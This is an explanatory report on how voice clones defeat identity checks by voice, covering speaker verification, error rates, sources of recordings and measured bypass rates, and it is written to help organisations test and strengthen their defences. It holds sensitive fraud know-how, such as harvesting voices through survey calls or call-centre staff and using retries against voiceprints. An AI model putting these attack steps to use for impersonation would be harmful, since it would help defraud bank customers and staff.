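# Voice cloning and identity checks by voice: how recordings are obtained and which defences work

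## How a voice is used to prove identity

Voice authentication treats a person's voice as evidence of who they are. Banks, government offices and companies use it mostly over the telephone, where staff cannot see the caller and have little other evidence of identity. It assumes that one person cannot easily produce another person's voice, which was true for most of the telephone's history. Voice clones, which are synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, have weakened that assumption. How much this matters to an organisation depends on what its check measures.

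Some organisations leave the comparison to software. Speaker verification checks whether a caller is who they claim to be by comparing a sample of their speech with a voiceprint, the stored numerical summary of the claimed person's voice. *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (Lepage and Dehak, 2026) distinguishes this task from speaker identification, which assigns an unknown voice to one of several enrolled people.

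Sometimes the only identity check is an employee recognising the speaker's voice, as when a finance clerk acts on a call from a director he has worked with for years. Nobody enrols a voice or sets a threshold, and the check leaves no score for an auditor to review. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a UK energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a synthetic imitation of its parent company's chief executive. It also reports a listening experiment in which people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

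Software is easier to examine than a clerk's ear, because each step produces something an operator can measure.

### From a recording to a decision

The first step is enrolment. According to HSBC's *Voice ID FAQs* for customers in Qatar, a customer rings an enrolment line with an account or card number and a telephone banking PIN. The customer then repeats the phrase "My voice is my password" up to five times, until the system has three good recordings. The voiceprint is therefore only as reliable as the identity check that precedes it. An impostor who already has the PIN could enrol his own voice under the customer's name, and the system would then accept him as the customer.

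Next, the software reduces each recording to a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Lepage and Dehak trace how engineers have built these lists, from a statistical method called the i-vector to neural networks trained on recordings labelled by speaker. Throughout, the aim has been for one person's embeddings to lie close together and far from other people's, whatever the words, mood, background noise or line quality. When a customer has supplied several enrolment recordings, systems often average their embeddings, as *Attention Back-end for Automatic Speaker Verification with Multiple Enrollment Utterances* (2021) describes.

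Banks explain this step to customers differently. In its launch announcement of February 2016, HSBC described a cross-check of "over 100 unique identifiers", including the speed of speech and the shape of the larynx. This is a fair description of what shapes a voice, but nobody assigns one number in a neural system to the larynx and another to the accent. Training determines what the numbers represent, and it favours whatever distinguishes the speakers in the training data.

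When someone calls, the software computes a fresh embedding and scores its similarity to the voiceprint. The simplest common score is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two lists of numbers **a** and **b**:

$$s(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\lVert\mathbf{a}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

Lists pointing in the same direction score 1, and lists at right angles score 0. For a simplified voiceprint of only two numbers, (3, 4), a call that produced (4, 3) would score 24/25, or 0.96, and one that produced (4, −3) would score 0. The score measures only resemblance, so 0.96 does not mean a 96% chance that the caller is the customer, even though HSBC calls its own output a "confidence score".

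Finally, the software compares the score with a threshold chosen by the bank or its supplier. It accepts the caller if the score is above the threshold and rejects the caller if it is below. A rejection seldom ends the call. HSBC's customers in Qatar get two chances to say the phrase and then go through to an agent. According to HSBC's *Voice ID* page for UK customers, an agent asks security questions if noise or a bad line prevents a match. A fraudster who fails the voice check in this way then faces the older check that the voiceprint was supposed to improve on.

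### Fixed phrases and free conversation

HSBC's passphrase is a text-dependent, or active, check, in which the customer says the same words at enrolment and on every call. The software compares recordings of the same words and needs only a few seconds of speech. The drawback is that the words never change. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which contains the US standards agency NIST's rules for access to government systems, does not count passwords as resistant to replay, because the user supplies the same thing each time. A spoken passphrase has the same weakness unless the system can recognise a recording.

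A passive check is text-independent, meaning it works on whatever the caller says. Nuance (2013), the supplier, announced that Barclays had introduced one for its wealth-management clients. While a client talked normally with an agent for 20 to 30 seconds, the software compared the voice with the one on file and silently alerted the agent when it matched. If the voice did not match, or if the client wanted a transaction above a set limit, the agent went back to security questions. Nuance reported that 84% of the clients enrolled and that the system verified 95% of those on first use.

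A bank can use both verification and identification. HSBC UK (2020) described a system that first checks the passphrase, then keeps analysing the call in the background to check that the same person is still speaking and to compare the voice with a library of known fraudsters' voiceprints. That library search is identification, and it can catch a repeat offender who uses his own voice. It is much less useful when the fraudster speaks through a clone, because the bank then hears an imitation of the customer.

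### What the error rates measure

A threshold produces two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people's voices that the system accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between samples of the same person's voice that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate, so neither rate means much without the other.

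Temoshok and colleagues require biometric systems in general to have a false match rate of no more than 0.01% and recommend a false non-match rate of no more than 5%, but they bar voice comparison altogether.

| Comparisons | Rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 with the wrong person | 0.01% false match | about 1 impostor accepted |
| 10,000 with the right person | 5% false non-match | about 500 customers rejected |

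The imbalance is deliberate. Temoshok and colleagues note that operators usually favour a low false match rate because a rejected customer can try again or prove identity some other way. The rejections still add up at a large bank. HSBC UK reported 8.75 million voice verifications in 2019, and if 5% of that many genuine attempts were rejected, more than 430,000 would need a retry or a fallback. Buyers should therefore test the fallback as carefully as the voice system.

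Researchers often summarise the two rates with a single figure, the equal error rate. They adjust the threshold until the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, then report that rate. *Enkidu* (2025), a paper on protecting voices against cloning, also uses the similarity score at that point as its threshold for accepting a match. The equal error rate is useful for ranking systems on the same test data, but it does not give the false acceptance rate at the threshold a bank uses, which will normally be stricter.

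### Why a false match rate does not cover imitation

Testers normally measure the false match rate with what the standards call zero-effort impostors. They take recordings of other people speaking in their own voices, without trying to imitate anyone, and count how often one passes as the target.

A random guess at a four-digit PIN succeeds one time in 10,000, the same rate as in the example above, but that rate doesn't apply to a thief who has seen the PIN written down. Likewise, the zero-effort rate can't be used to calculate how often a mimic or a cloning system will succeed, because it describes attempts that don't imitate the target's voice. One reason Temoshok and colleagues give for restricting biometrics of every kind is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". Defenders against clones need to know the bypass rate, the share of synthetic samples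 that speaker verification accepts as the target person, and they can measure it only by testing with synthetic samples.

A person can fool a voice check by mimicry, without a machine. In 2017 a BBC reporter, Dan Simmons, opened an HSBC account and enrolled in Voice ID, and his non-identical twin, Joe, then phoned the bank and mimicked him. BBC News' *BBC fools HSBC voice recognition security system* reports that Joe failed seven times and got in on the eighth. He could see balances and recent transactions, and the system offered him a transfer between accounts, but he could not withdraw money. If each try had carried the zero-effort chance of one in 10,000, a set of eight tries would have had about a one in 1,250 chance of success.

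One pair of twins is too few to estimate an error rate, and twins are an unusually hard case. HSBC officials made a similar objection in The Guardian's *HSBC voice recognition system breached by customer's twin* (2017), saying that a real fraudster would not have the customer sitting beside him. They added that the system could detect synthetic voices. A BBC researcher also found that the system still allowed new attempts after 20 deliberate failures in 12 minutes, a weakness unrelated to twins. HSBC then cut the limit to three.

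### Three separate questions

Claims about voice security often run together three questions that need different tests.

- *Is this the right person?* Speaker verification addresses this, and only this.
- *Is this human speech?* A synthetic-speech detector decides whether a human or a machine produced the sound, whoever the speaker is.
- *Is someone speaking now?* A liveness check tests whether a person is physically present and talking at this moment.

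To see why one test cannot stand in for another, it helps to know what an attacker might send. Text-to-speech generates speech from written text. As Sun and colleagues lay out the process, the software turns the text into a sequence of speech sounds, predicts acoustic features for them, and renders those features as a waveform. To clone someone, it also takes in a numerical representation of the target speaker. Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. It extracts the words and the pitch from one person's recorded or live speech and combines them with a representation of the target, so that the same sentence comes out in another voice. (Sun and colleagues reserve "voice cloning" for the text-driven method, but either one can produce a clone.)

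That representation of the target is similar to a voiceprint, since both condense what distinguishes one speaker from others. A cloning system is therefore built to reproduce roughly what speaker verification measures, which is a good reason to expect clones to match the target's voiceprint better than strangers' voices do.

In a replay attack, the attacker plays back a genuine recording of the customer, so no synthesis is needed. In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a recording or a clone directly into the digital channel, bypassing the microphone. On an ordinary telephone call, the bank does not control the caller's microphone and has limited means of telling whether one was used.

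| What reaches the bank | The right person? | Human speech? | Someone speaking now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human mimic | No | Yes | Yes |
| A replayed recording of the customer | The voice is, the caller is not | Yes | No |
| A text-to-speech clone | No | No | No |
| Live voice conversion | No | No | Yes, but it is the attacker |

A perfect detector of synthetic speech would still accept a replayed recording, because the recording is of human speech, and a test of whether the caller can respond in the moment would accept live voice conversion.

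Newer systems try to answer the first two questions together. *Large Audio Language Models for Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification* (Savelyeva, Perunova and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a verification model and a detector, combined by merging their scores or by running one after the other. A single error rate for such a system can mislead buyers. *ELEAT-SAGA* (2026), which proposes one of these combined systems, reports an equal error rate that pools false acceptances of ordinary impostors and of fake speech. With simple pooling, the result depends on the proportion of each in the test set. Suppose a system wrongly accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 20% of clones. A test set with equal numbers of each would show a false acceptance rate of 10.5%, while one with nine impostors to every clone would show 2.9%, even though the system is no safer against clones.

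### Why banks adopted voiceprints

Banks adopted voiceprints because the checks they replaced were slow and insecure. Customers forgot PINs and the answers to security questions, and every reset took up an agent's time. Barclays said that with voiceprints, the time needed to verify its wealthier clients fell from a minute and a half to under ten seconds. The answers to security questions were also no longer secret. An officer of the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit, told KQED in 2024 that criminals could easily get people's Social Security numbers, addresses and phone numbers. A voiceprint is a better defence than the older checks against a fraudster who has stolen personal details but cannot alter his voice.

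HSBC launched Voice ID in the UK in February 2016, as part of a plan to offer voice and fingerprint checks to 15 million customers. HSBC UK (2021) announced that the system had prevented almost £249 million of attempted telephone fraud in a year, and that 2.8 million active customers were using it.

HSBC did not explain how it calculated its £249 million figure. It might be the sums that fraudsters asked for, or the balances of the accounts they tried to enter, which would be far larger. The bank's other figures are hard to reconcile with it. HSBC put the total since launch at over £395 million from 29,000 fraudulent calls in March 2020, and at over £981 million from 43,000 calls in May 2021. The £249 million "in the last year" is less than half of that £586 million increase over fourteen months. The average per call also rises, from about £14,000 in the earlier total to about £42,000 for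 the calls added since. The count covers only the fraud that the bank noticed, so a caller whose imitation succeeded would not appear in it.

Even a reliable figure would describe callers in 2020 and 2021, before voice cloning became cheap. Savelyeva and colleagues now call high-quality fake speech "inexpensive and scalable". In its announcement, HSBC explained the system's success by saying that fraudsters may steal or guess personal information, "but they can't replicate someone's voice". Bank of Scotland still tells customers on its *Voice ID* page that "only you" can access your account information by voice.

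## Where attackers get recordings and what the recordings make possible

Cloning software needs a recording of the person it imitates. An organisation that accepts voices as evidence of identity therefore has to judge how easily an attacker could record its customers and staff, and what the attacker could do with the recording.

Published cases rarely link a cloned voice to the recording it was made from. Investigators have shown that a voice was synthetic without identifying the source recording, and journalists have found large stores of exposed recordings but no clones made from them.

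### Public speech and recordings held by acquaintances

Talks, podcasts, company results calls and social media videos are the easiest recordings to obtain. An attacker can download them without contacting or alerting the speaker. FS-ISAC, an industry group through which financial firms share threat information, warns in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024) that executives are especially vulnerable because so much public footage of them exists.

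Some well-known clones imitate officials who speak in public as part of their job, so an attacker has little reason to look for a private recording. Newsday describes robocalls that imitated President Joe Biden and tried to dissuade Democrats from voting in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported a more local case in October, in which scammers impersonated a particular sheriff.

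Many private individuals also put their voices online. The security company McAfee surveyed 7,054 adults in seven countries for *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023), and 53% said they shared their voice online at least once a week. In India, 86% did. The question did not distinguish public videos from voice notes to friends, so the share with public recordings is probably lower.

Friends, colleagues, relatives and former partners may hold hours of someone's speech, including voice notes, and could use it to clone the person's voice. The best-documented case of a clone made by an acquaintance comes from a school near Baltimore. In January 2024 a recording spread on social media in which the principal of Pikesville High School, Eric Eiswert, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. According to Michigan Public's *A Baltimore-area teacher is accused of using AI* (2024), police accused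 the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, of cloning Eiswert's voice in retaliation for an investigation. Eiswert had been investigating him over $1,916 in school funds. Outside experts helped the police analyse the recording and judged it unlikely to be authentic.

Newsday reported that Darien received four months in jail in April 2025. He had entered an Alford plea to one misdemeanour, acknowledging the evidence against him without directly admitting guilt.

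The case is good evidence that a colleague with a grudge can produce a damaging clone of someone who isn't famous. It is weaker evidence about where attackers get recordings, because neither outlet identified the recording used to make the clone. A subordinate could have recorded the principal in any meeting, or a parent could have done so at a school event. The clone was also meant to influence public opinion, so it didn't have to pass an identity check.

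An acquaintance who has recordings of a customer's voice may also be able to answer the security questions. A former partner with years of voice messages, for example, probably knows the customer's date of birth, address and first school, and may once have had access to the customer's phone. A bank that checks both the voice and the answers therefore gets less protection from the second check than it expects.

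Cases with weaker evidence of cloning are common. In *When your voice is no longer proof*, Seth (2026) describes a 67-year-old man in Kolkata who transferred 95,990 rupees in less than an hour because a caller sounded exactly like an acquaintance. Seth presents this as cloning but gives no analysis of the call, and a human mimic with a good story could have had the same result. McAfee notes that the match may not need to be near-perfect, because people who expect to hear a loved one tend to hear one.

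### Recordings made during a call

An attacker who has no recording can phone the victim and make one. Which?'s *Scammers use AI voice cloning to make fraudulent payments* reports a warning from National Trading Standards, a UK consumer-protection body, that criminals are questioning people in telephone surveys, cloning their voices from the answers, and using the clones to set up direct debits without the victims' knowledge. The head of National Trading Standards' scams team said that criminals were using AI "to trick legitimate systems into processing fraudulent payments".

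This is the most relevant of the warnings for a company that checks voices, because the clone is used against the company itself. It also deserves more weight than a rumour, because an official body is reporting what its own staff are seeing. A single case traced from the survey call to the clone to the payment would be stronger evidence.

The warning about silent calls is much better known but is supported by much less evidence. In the usual version, the caller stays silent, the victim says "hello" a few times, and the caller clones the voice from that. TechNave's *MCMC warns there is a new silent-call scam* attributes one such warning to Malaysia's communications regulator. Authorities in Tangerang issued another, according to OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Fraud Scheme in Indonesia* (2026). OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Used in Silent Call Phone Scams in France* (2026) makes the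 strongest claim, that fraudsters have already taken money from victims' contacts this way. But that entry is an AI-generated summary in a database of reported incidents, and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

In Malaysia, where the regulator issued its warning, a police officer quoted by The Vibes said the police had received no reports of silent calls being used to record voices for AI fraud, though he still advised caution. AARP, the US organisation for older people, asked the Better Business Bureau about the related scare over calls that coax people into saying "yes". The bureau had heard from many people who got such calls, but none had lost money.

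No confirmed case seems to support the silent-call warning, and there is a technical reason to doubt it. Someone who answers "Hello? Who's there?" gives the caller about two seconds of speech. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026) found that the match between clones and their targets dropped sharply when samples were shorter than two seconds. A survey caller, by contrast, gets minutes of speech from someone who is trying to answer clearly.

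Silent calls also have more ordinary explanations. Kaspersky's *Why do you get silent phone calls?* lists muted microphones, faulty headsets and problems at the phone company. A scammer may also just want to know whether anyone answers the number. The usual advice to hang up does no harm, but an organisation with limited time for training should spend it on callers who keep people talking.

### Leaked archives

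A leaked archive can give an attacker thousands of voices at once, often labelled. Neon was an app that paid people to record their phone calls and sold the recordings to AI firms. In September 2025 the news site TechCrunch found that any logged-in user could access other people's data, and the founder took the app offline. SC Media reported that the servers exposed transcripts and public links to the raw audio. They also exposed both parties' phone numbers and each call's time and length, according to iDrop News' *This Popular Call Recording App Wasn’t Just Selling Your Data*.

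The phone numbers make such an archive more useful to an attacker than the same hours of anonymous speech, because they identify the speaker and the people the speaker talks to. That is most of what an attacker needs to plan a call to a relative. Techlomedia (2025) noted transcripts suggesting that users had recorded real-world conversations without telling the other person, apparently to earn money from the app.

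Mercor, a startup that hires specialists to produce training data for AI companies, confirmed a breach in April 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to hold as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. The gang posted two videos purportedly showing contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. According to Biometric Update's *AI company’s breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier*, the stolen material appears to include identity documents, face data and voice data. Mercor has not confirmed the scale of the leak or that the data is genuine.

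If the reports are right, this loss is worse for its victims than Neon. Oravys, a vendor with an interest in the subject, describes a sign-up process in which contractors scanned a passport or driving licence, took a selfie and then read prompts aloud in a quiet room. A thief would have both clean speech and proof of identity for the same person. *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported that at least seven groups of plaintiffs had filed class actions by late April.

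No fraud has been publicly linked to either leak. Even if frauds had followed, they would be hard to trace to a leak, because a clone does not show which recording it was made from. Organisations that record calls "for training and quality purposes" should treat their own archives as a possible source of material for cloning, since these hold customers' voices alongside their names and account numbers.

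### From a recording to a call

An attack has four stages. Someone gathers recordings, a model captures what is distinctive about the speaker's voice, the model generates new speech, and the attacker delivers it by phone or in a message. Each stage has its own limits, and defenders can see some stages much better than others.

The attacker's problem at the gathering stage is quality. Background noise, music and other speakers make a recording less useful, as does speech in a different language from the one the attacker wants to generate. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* reports that similarity fell by about 0.05 on average when the sample and the generated speech were in different languages. A defender can't detect the gathering when the source is a public video, but it can detect unusual access to its own call archive and ask staff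 to report callers who seem to want conversation more than help.

The capturing stage takes place on the attacker's computer, or on a cloning company's, and leaves the target organisation nothing to observe. How it works still matters, because it explains why the attacker doesn't need a recording of any particular words. A clear account is in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), the paper that introduced Microsoft's cloning system VALL-E. VALL-E treats sound as a string of codes, much as a language model treats text, and learns the probability

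$$p(\mathbf{C}\mid \mathbf{x}, \tilde{\mathbf{C}})$$

Here **C** is the string of sound codes to generate, **x** is the sequence of speech sounds in the new sentence, and **C̃** is the string of codes for the sample recording. The model takes the words from **x** and the voice from **C̃**. When the researchers withheld the sample from the first part of the model in one experiment, similarity to the speaker fell from 0.585 to 0.236, while the rate of wrong words stayed at 5.9%.

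Customers who have said a bank's fixed passphrase, such as "My voice is my password", only on calls to the bank are no safer for it, because an attacker can clone their voice from a recording of an unrelated conversation and use the clone to generate the phrase.

Unusual voices are harder to clone. VALL-E, which was trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people, did worse on speakers with varied accents. McAfee likewise found that voices with an unusual pace, rhythm or style were harder to copy. A customer with a rare accent may therefore be a little safer than average, but banks should not offer this as reassurance.

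Generated speech used to have flaws that listeners could notice. VALL-E slurred, skipped or repeated some words, and McAfee's researchers found tools that stumbled over acronyms and pauses and conveyed emotion poorly. VALL-E also copied the acoustics and mood of its sample, which was a subtler clue. A clone made from a talk in an echoing hall would echo too, and a cheerful sample would be a poor basis for a call about an emergency.

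Defenders should not build a check on clues like these. In *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake*, Lyu (2025) writes that clones now have natural emotion, pauses and breathing noise, and that the signs people once listened for have largely disappeared. Lyu researches deepfake detection, and this is his professional judgement; he gives no measurement for it. The published tests broadly agree with him.

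An attacker can deliver a cloned voice in a voicemail or voice message, which avoids any problem of timing but can't answer questions. An attacker who types replies into text-to-speech software can answer, but with a delay. McAfee points out that an unexpected question may force the attacker to generate a new response, leaving an unnatural pause. Voice conversion lets the attacker speak instead of typing. Software that composes its own replies also removes the need to type, and Lyu expected synthetic callers of that kind to become common during 2026. A long pause is therefore suspicious, but the lack of one doesn't show that the caller is genuine.

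A traditional phone line probably helps the attacker on balance. It carries only sound from roughly 300 to 3,400 hertz, which makes the clone sound less like the speaker but also removes high-frequency detail in which a listener or a detector might have noticed something wrong. Listeners also expect people to sound slightly unlike themselves on the phone.

At this stage, the sound of the call is less useful to the organisation as evidence than the number and device it came from, what the caller asks for, and how he reacts to an offer to ring him back on the number on file.

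### Are three seconds enough?

The claim that three seconds of speech are enough to clone a voice comes from two sources, both published in the first half of 2023. In January, the VALL-E paper described a system that worked from a three-second sample. In May, McAfee published a trial of its own and said in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Voice Scams on the Rise*, that its researchers had found "you can clone a voice from just three seconds of audio".

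In a small trial, McAfee's team cloned the voice of one of its own researchers from three to four seconds of speech and estimated the result at an "85% match". The researchers judged the match themselves, on a scale where 85% or more counted as high, so the figure does not measure how many listeners or voice checks the clone would fool. The team got a better clone after recording 100 prompts, and reaching what it estimated as a 95% match took more investment and effort.

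The VALL-E paper is much more informative because the researchers tested the same system on both people and a machine. Six native speakers rated how similar each clone sounded to the target on a scale from 1 to 5, and a speaker-verification model scored the similarity from −1 to 1. The recordings came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and VCTK, which has more varied accents.

| Test, with three-second samples | Clone | Real speech from the same person |
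|---|---|---|
| Listeners, LibriSpeech | 4.38 | 4.5 |
| Listeners, VCTK | 3.81 | 4.29 |
| Verification model, LibriSpeech | 0.580 | 0.754 |
| Verification model, VCTK | 0.382 | 0.546 |

Listeners rated clones of the audiobook voices almost as highly as real recordings, with a difference close to the margin of error. Machine scoring still showed a clear gap between the two. The paper supports the popular claim for human listeners, at least when the sample is clean and the system is familiar with the speaker's accent. It doesn't show that three seconds of audio will get an attacker past a voiceprint system.

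It also doesn't show that they won't, because the researchers set no threshold for accepting a match. Guessing one from the table would be risky. Real speakers in the VCTK test scored 0.546 on average, lower than the clones in the LibriSpeech test, so a threshold low enough to accept the typical real speaker in VCTK would also have accepted the typical clone in LibriSpeech.

More speech improves the clones, though by less than the rise in their raw scores. Clones made from three, five and ten seconds of VCTK speech scored 0.382, 0.423 and 0.484. Real speech also scored higher when the model had a longer sample for comparison, at 0.546, 0.591 and 0.620. The gap between clone and real speech was about the same at three and five seconds (0.164 and 0.168) and narrowed to 0.136 at ten seconds.

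Newer systems produce better clones from the same few seconds of audio. *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that its clones matched or beat real recordings on naturalness and similarity to the speaker, and claims human parity only on the LibriSpeech and VCTK datasets. *When Fine-Tuning is Not Enough* (2025) reports cloning participants' voices from as little as one sentence, with every clone scoring above 0.70 on a speaker-verification model. That score can't be compared with VALL-E's 0.580, because a different model produced it. In the August 2026 tests that found a sharp drop below two seconds, similarity stopped improving at about four seconds.

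Anyone who quotes these results should check which kind of success they describe. The listening tests show that a few seconds of clean speech can produce a voice that people accept, and an organisation that relies on employees recognising voices should plan for this. The results for machines are scores from research models under laboratory conditions. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, did count how often a voiceprint system accepted cloned voices, but they gave the cloning software 20 minutes of speech from each person. A bank has to test its own system, at the threshold it uses, to find out how much speech is enough to defeat it.

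### How exposed three people are

To judge someone's exposure, it is more useful to ask who could get a usable recording, how difficult that would be, and what the voice would give access to than to count the hours of their speech online. Hours are a poor measure if a few seconds can be enough.

| | Executive | Customer with little public speech | Call-centre employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can get | Hours of talks and interviews | A voicemail greeting, or the answers to a survey call | Several minutes per call, on request |
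| An insider or acquaintance can get | Recorded meetings | Years of voice messages | The employer's call archive |
| The voice may open | Payments and exceptions that staff approve | The customer's own accounts | Password resets, and the trust of customers and colleagues |
| Assume a clone is available to | Anyone | Anyone who picks this customer | Anyone who can ring the call centre |

The executive's exposure is the simplest to judge and the hardest to reduce, because shareholders and customers expect executives to speak in public. Public recordings have one weakness for attackers, because people sound different on stage than when they ask a colleague for a favour. But the finance clerk who receives the call may know the executive mostly from company videos, and would then recognise the stage voice. Security plans should treat an executive's voice as public information.

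A customer with no podcast or public videos is safer from attackers who will accept any victim, because easier ones are available. This doesn't protect the customer from someone who is targeting them in particular. Suppose one customer in a thousand has a relative, former partner or colleague who would be willing to try. A bank with a million voiceprints would then have a thousand customers who aren't protected by their lack of public recordings. A leak like Neon's also removes the protection, because it gives strangers a list of labelled voices to choose from.

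Organisations tend to overlook call-centre employees as a source of voice recordings. FS-ISAC notes that attackers typically capture the voices of ordinary staff through phone calls or online meetings, because they have little presence in the media. Call-centre employees also have to talk to strangers, so an attacker can ring with a routine question, record the answer, then ring again and steer the conversation towards whatever he wants to hear. If an employee speaks for two minutes on each of 40 calls a day, 230 days a year, the employer's archive gains more than 300 hours of that voice a year.

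An IT helpdesk may reset a password for a caller who sounds like such an employee, and a customer who spoke to "Sarah from the fraud team" on Monday may well believe a clone of her voice on Wednesday. Few people think of these voices as worth stealing, because the employees can't approve large transfers. A bank deciding which voices to protect should first consider what its own staff will do for a familiar caller, and only then look at seniority.

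### Why deleting recordings helps only a little

McAfee advises people to share their posts only with friends and family. This is reasonable, and it removes the recordings that are easiest to find. But it doesn't affect recordings that friends and family hold or copies that someone has already made, and an attacker who has already cloned a voice no longer needs the recording. Most importantly, deletion has to be almost complete to work, because cutting someone's public speech from ten hours to ten minutes still leaves far more than a cloning system needs to fool a listener.

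Deletion helps more when an organisation applies it to its own archive. If a company keeps call recordings for three months instead of seven years, a breach will expose fewer recordings and fewer people. Storing the audio separately from names and account numbers would also make a stolen archive harder to use, because the recordings would be unlabelled. Neither measure protects anyone whose voice is available elsewhere.

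A customer can replace a stolen password. But if a bank deletes his voiceprint and enrols him again, the new voiceprint will summarise the same voice, so a clone will resemble it about as closely as it resembled the old one. Changing the passphrase does not help, because cloning software can produce any sentence. Voices change with age and illness, but a verification system has to tolerate such changes or it would lock out real customers. Once a good clone of a customer's voice is in circulation, the bank's remaining option is to stop treating his voice as sufficient proof of identity for as long as he banks there.

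## Testing a voiceprint system against synthetic speech

A bank that goes on using voiceprints needs to know how often its own system accepts a clone. For clones from one generator *g*, tested at a threshold τ, the bypass rate is a simple proportion:

$$B_g(\tau)=\frac{\text{clones from } g \text{ that score } \tau \text{ or higher}}{\text{all clones from } g \text{ tested}}$$

The result depends on the generator, the verification software, the enrolment recordings, the telephone line and the threshold. In one small experiment described below, changing two of these moved the rate from 0% to 100%. A bank can therefore treat published figures as a warning that it has a problem, but can't use them to work out how large the problem is on its own lines.

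### A laboratory test with fifty voices

Hong and colleagues reported the fullest published measurement in January 2026. They chose 25 men and 25 women at random from a public collection of Mandarin recordings and took 20 minutes of speech from each. They used this speech to train three freely available cloning systems, two for text-to-speech and one for voice conversion. Each system then produced 1,000 minutes of synthetic speech, 20 minutes per person.

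A speaker-verification model compared the clones with the real speakers. The researchers set its threshold to falsely accept 0.01% of ordinary impostors, the highest rate NIST's rules allow for the biometrics they permit.

| Cloning system | Bypass rate | Average similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech A | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| Text-to-speech B | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 0.558 |

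Even the least successful cloning system did more than 4,000 times better than an ordinary impostor would at this threshold.

A stricter threshold would probably not solve the problem, because some clones score as high as genuine recordings. Hong and colleagues put the typical score for two genuine recordings of the same person at 0.6 to 0.8. If the clones' scores were spread fairly evenly around their averages, the threshold was between 0.558 and 0.598, because fewer than half of the voice-conversion clones (average 0.558) passed and more than half of the clones from text-to-speech A (average 0.598) did. Raising it to 0.68 would stop about half of the clones from text-to-speech B (average 0.68) but also reject every genuine caller who scored between 0.6 and 0.68.

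Forensic examiners have encountered the same overlap. They often express their findings as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if two recordings came from the same person divided by its probability if they came from different people. In *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), some clones received ratios within the range of four genuine recordings, and the examiners did not flag them as synthetic. The ratio measures whose voice a recording resembles, so a good clone should score well.

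### What the experiment supports

Hong and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully support the claim in their abstract that cloning models "trained on very small samples can easily bypass commercial speaker verification systems". They tested a verification model they had trained themselves, using a published design and a public collection of recordings, rather than a commercial product. Twenty minutes of speech is also more than a stranger could easily get from most bank customers, though an executive's public talks would supply it.

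They also don't report any tests over a telephone channel, and it is hard to predict whether a phone line would lower the scores of clones or of genuine callers more. They don't report how many genuine speakers the model rejected at its threshold, so a reader can't tell whether a bank could have used that threshold.

Fifty speakers are also too few for a precise estimate. The samples total thousands of seconds, but clones of one person tend to pass or fail together. In the worst case, where each person's clones all get the same result, the margin of error on the 43.1% would be about 14 percentage points either way.

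The experiment used plenty of clean speech, which probably raised the bypass rates, but newer cloning systems would probably raise them further. I don't expect a bank's own bypass rate to match any of the three, but the experiment is strong evidence that a very low false match rate gives little protection against clones.

*ClearMask* (2025), a paper about protecting recordings from cloning, tested clones made on commercial platforms against a commercial speaker-recognition service, and over 80% passed. Almost all the clones passed a research model of the same design as the one Hong and colleagues used. According to the paper, ten seconds of clear speech is enough for such platforms to clone a voice. The result from the commercial service supports the claim that Hong and colleagues made about commercial software without testing any, although a general-purpose service differs from a bank's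 system, which has its own threshold and receives speech over phone lines.

It also came out five months before the paper by Hong and colleagues, who describe the weakness as "previously undocumented". Researchers had been attacking speaker verification with synthetic speech for years, but such attacks now need less data and computing power. Hong and colleagues note that attacks from around 2019 needed large amounts of both, while the systems they tested need minutes of speech and at most a few hours on one graphics processor.

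### How retries change the risk

Banks let callers try again because genuine customers sometimes fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

$$P_n = 1-(1-p)^n$$

For the voice-conversion clones, *p* is 0.431, so three attempts give 1 − 0.569³, or about 82%.

| Cloning system | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
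|---|---|---|---|
| Voice conversion | 43.1% | 68% | 82% |
| Text-to-speech A | 56.2% | 81% | 92% |
| Text-to-speech B | 82.7% | 97% | 99.5% |

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. All three face the same voiceprint, and the attacker may use the same clone each time, so whatever made the first attempt fail will probably affect the second. Some people are also harder to clone than others. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) notes that how well synthetic speech conveys a person's identity varies across speakers and linguistic conditions.

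In the extreme case, clones of 43.1% of customers would always pass and clones of the rest never would. Retries would then leave the attacker's chance against a randomly chosen customer at 43.1%. In a milder case, clones might pass 80% of the time for half the customers and 6.2% of the time for the other half. The average would still be 43.1%, but within three attempts the attacker would succeed against about 58% of customers.

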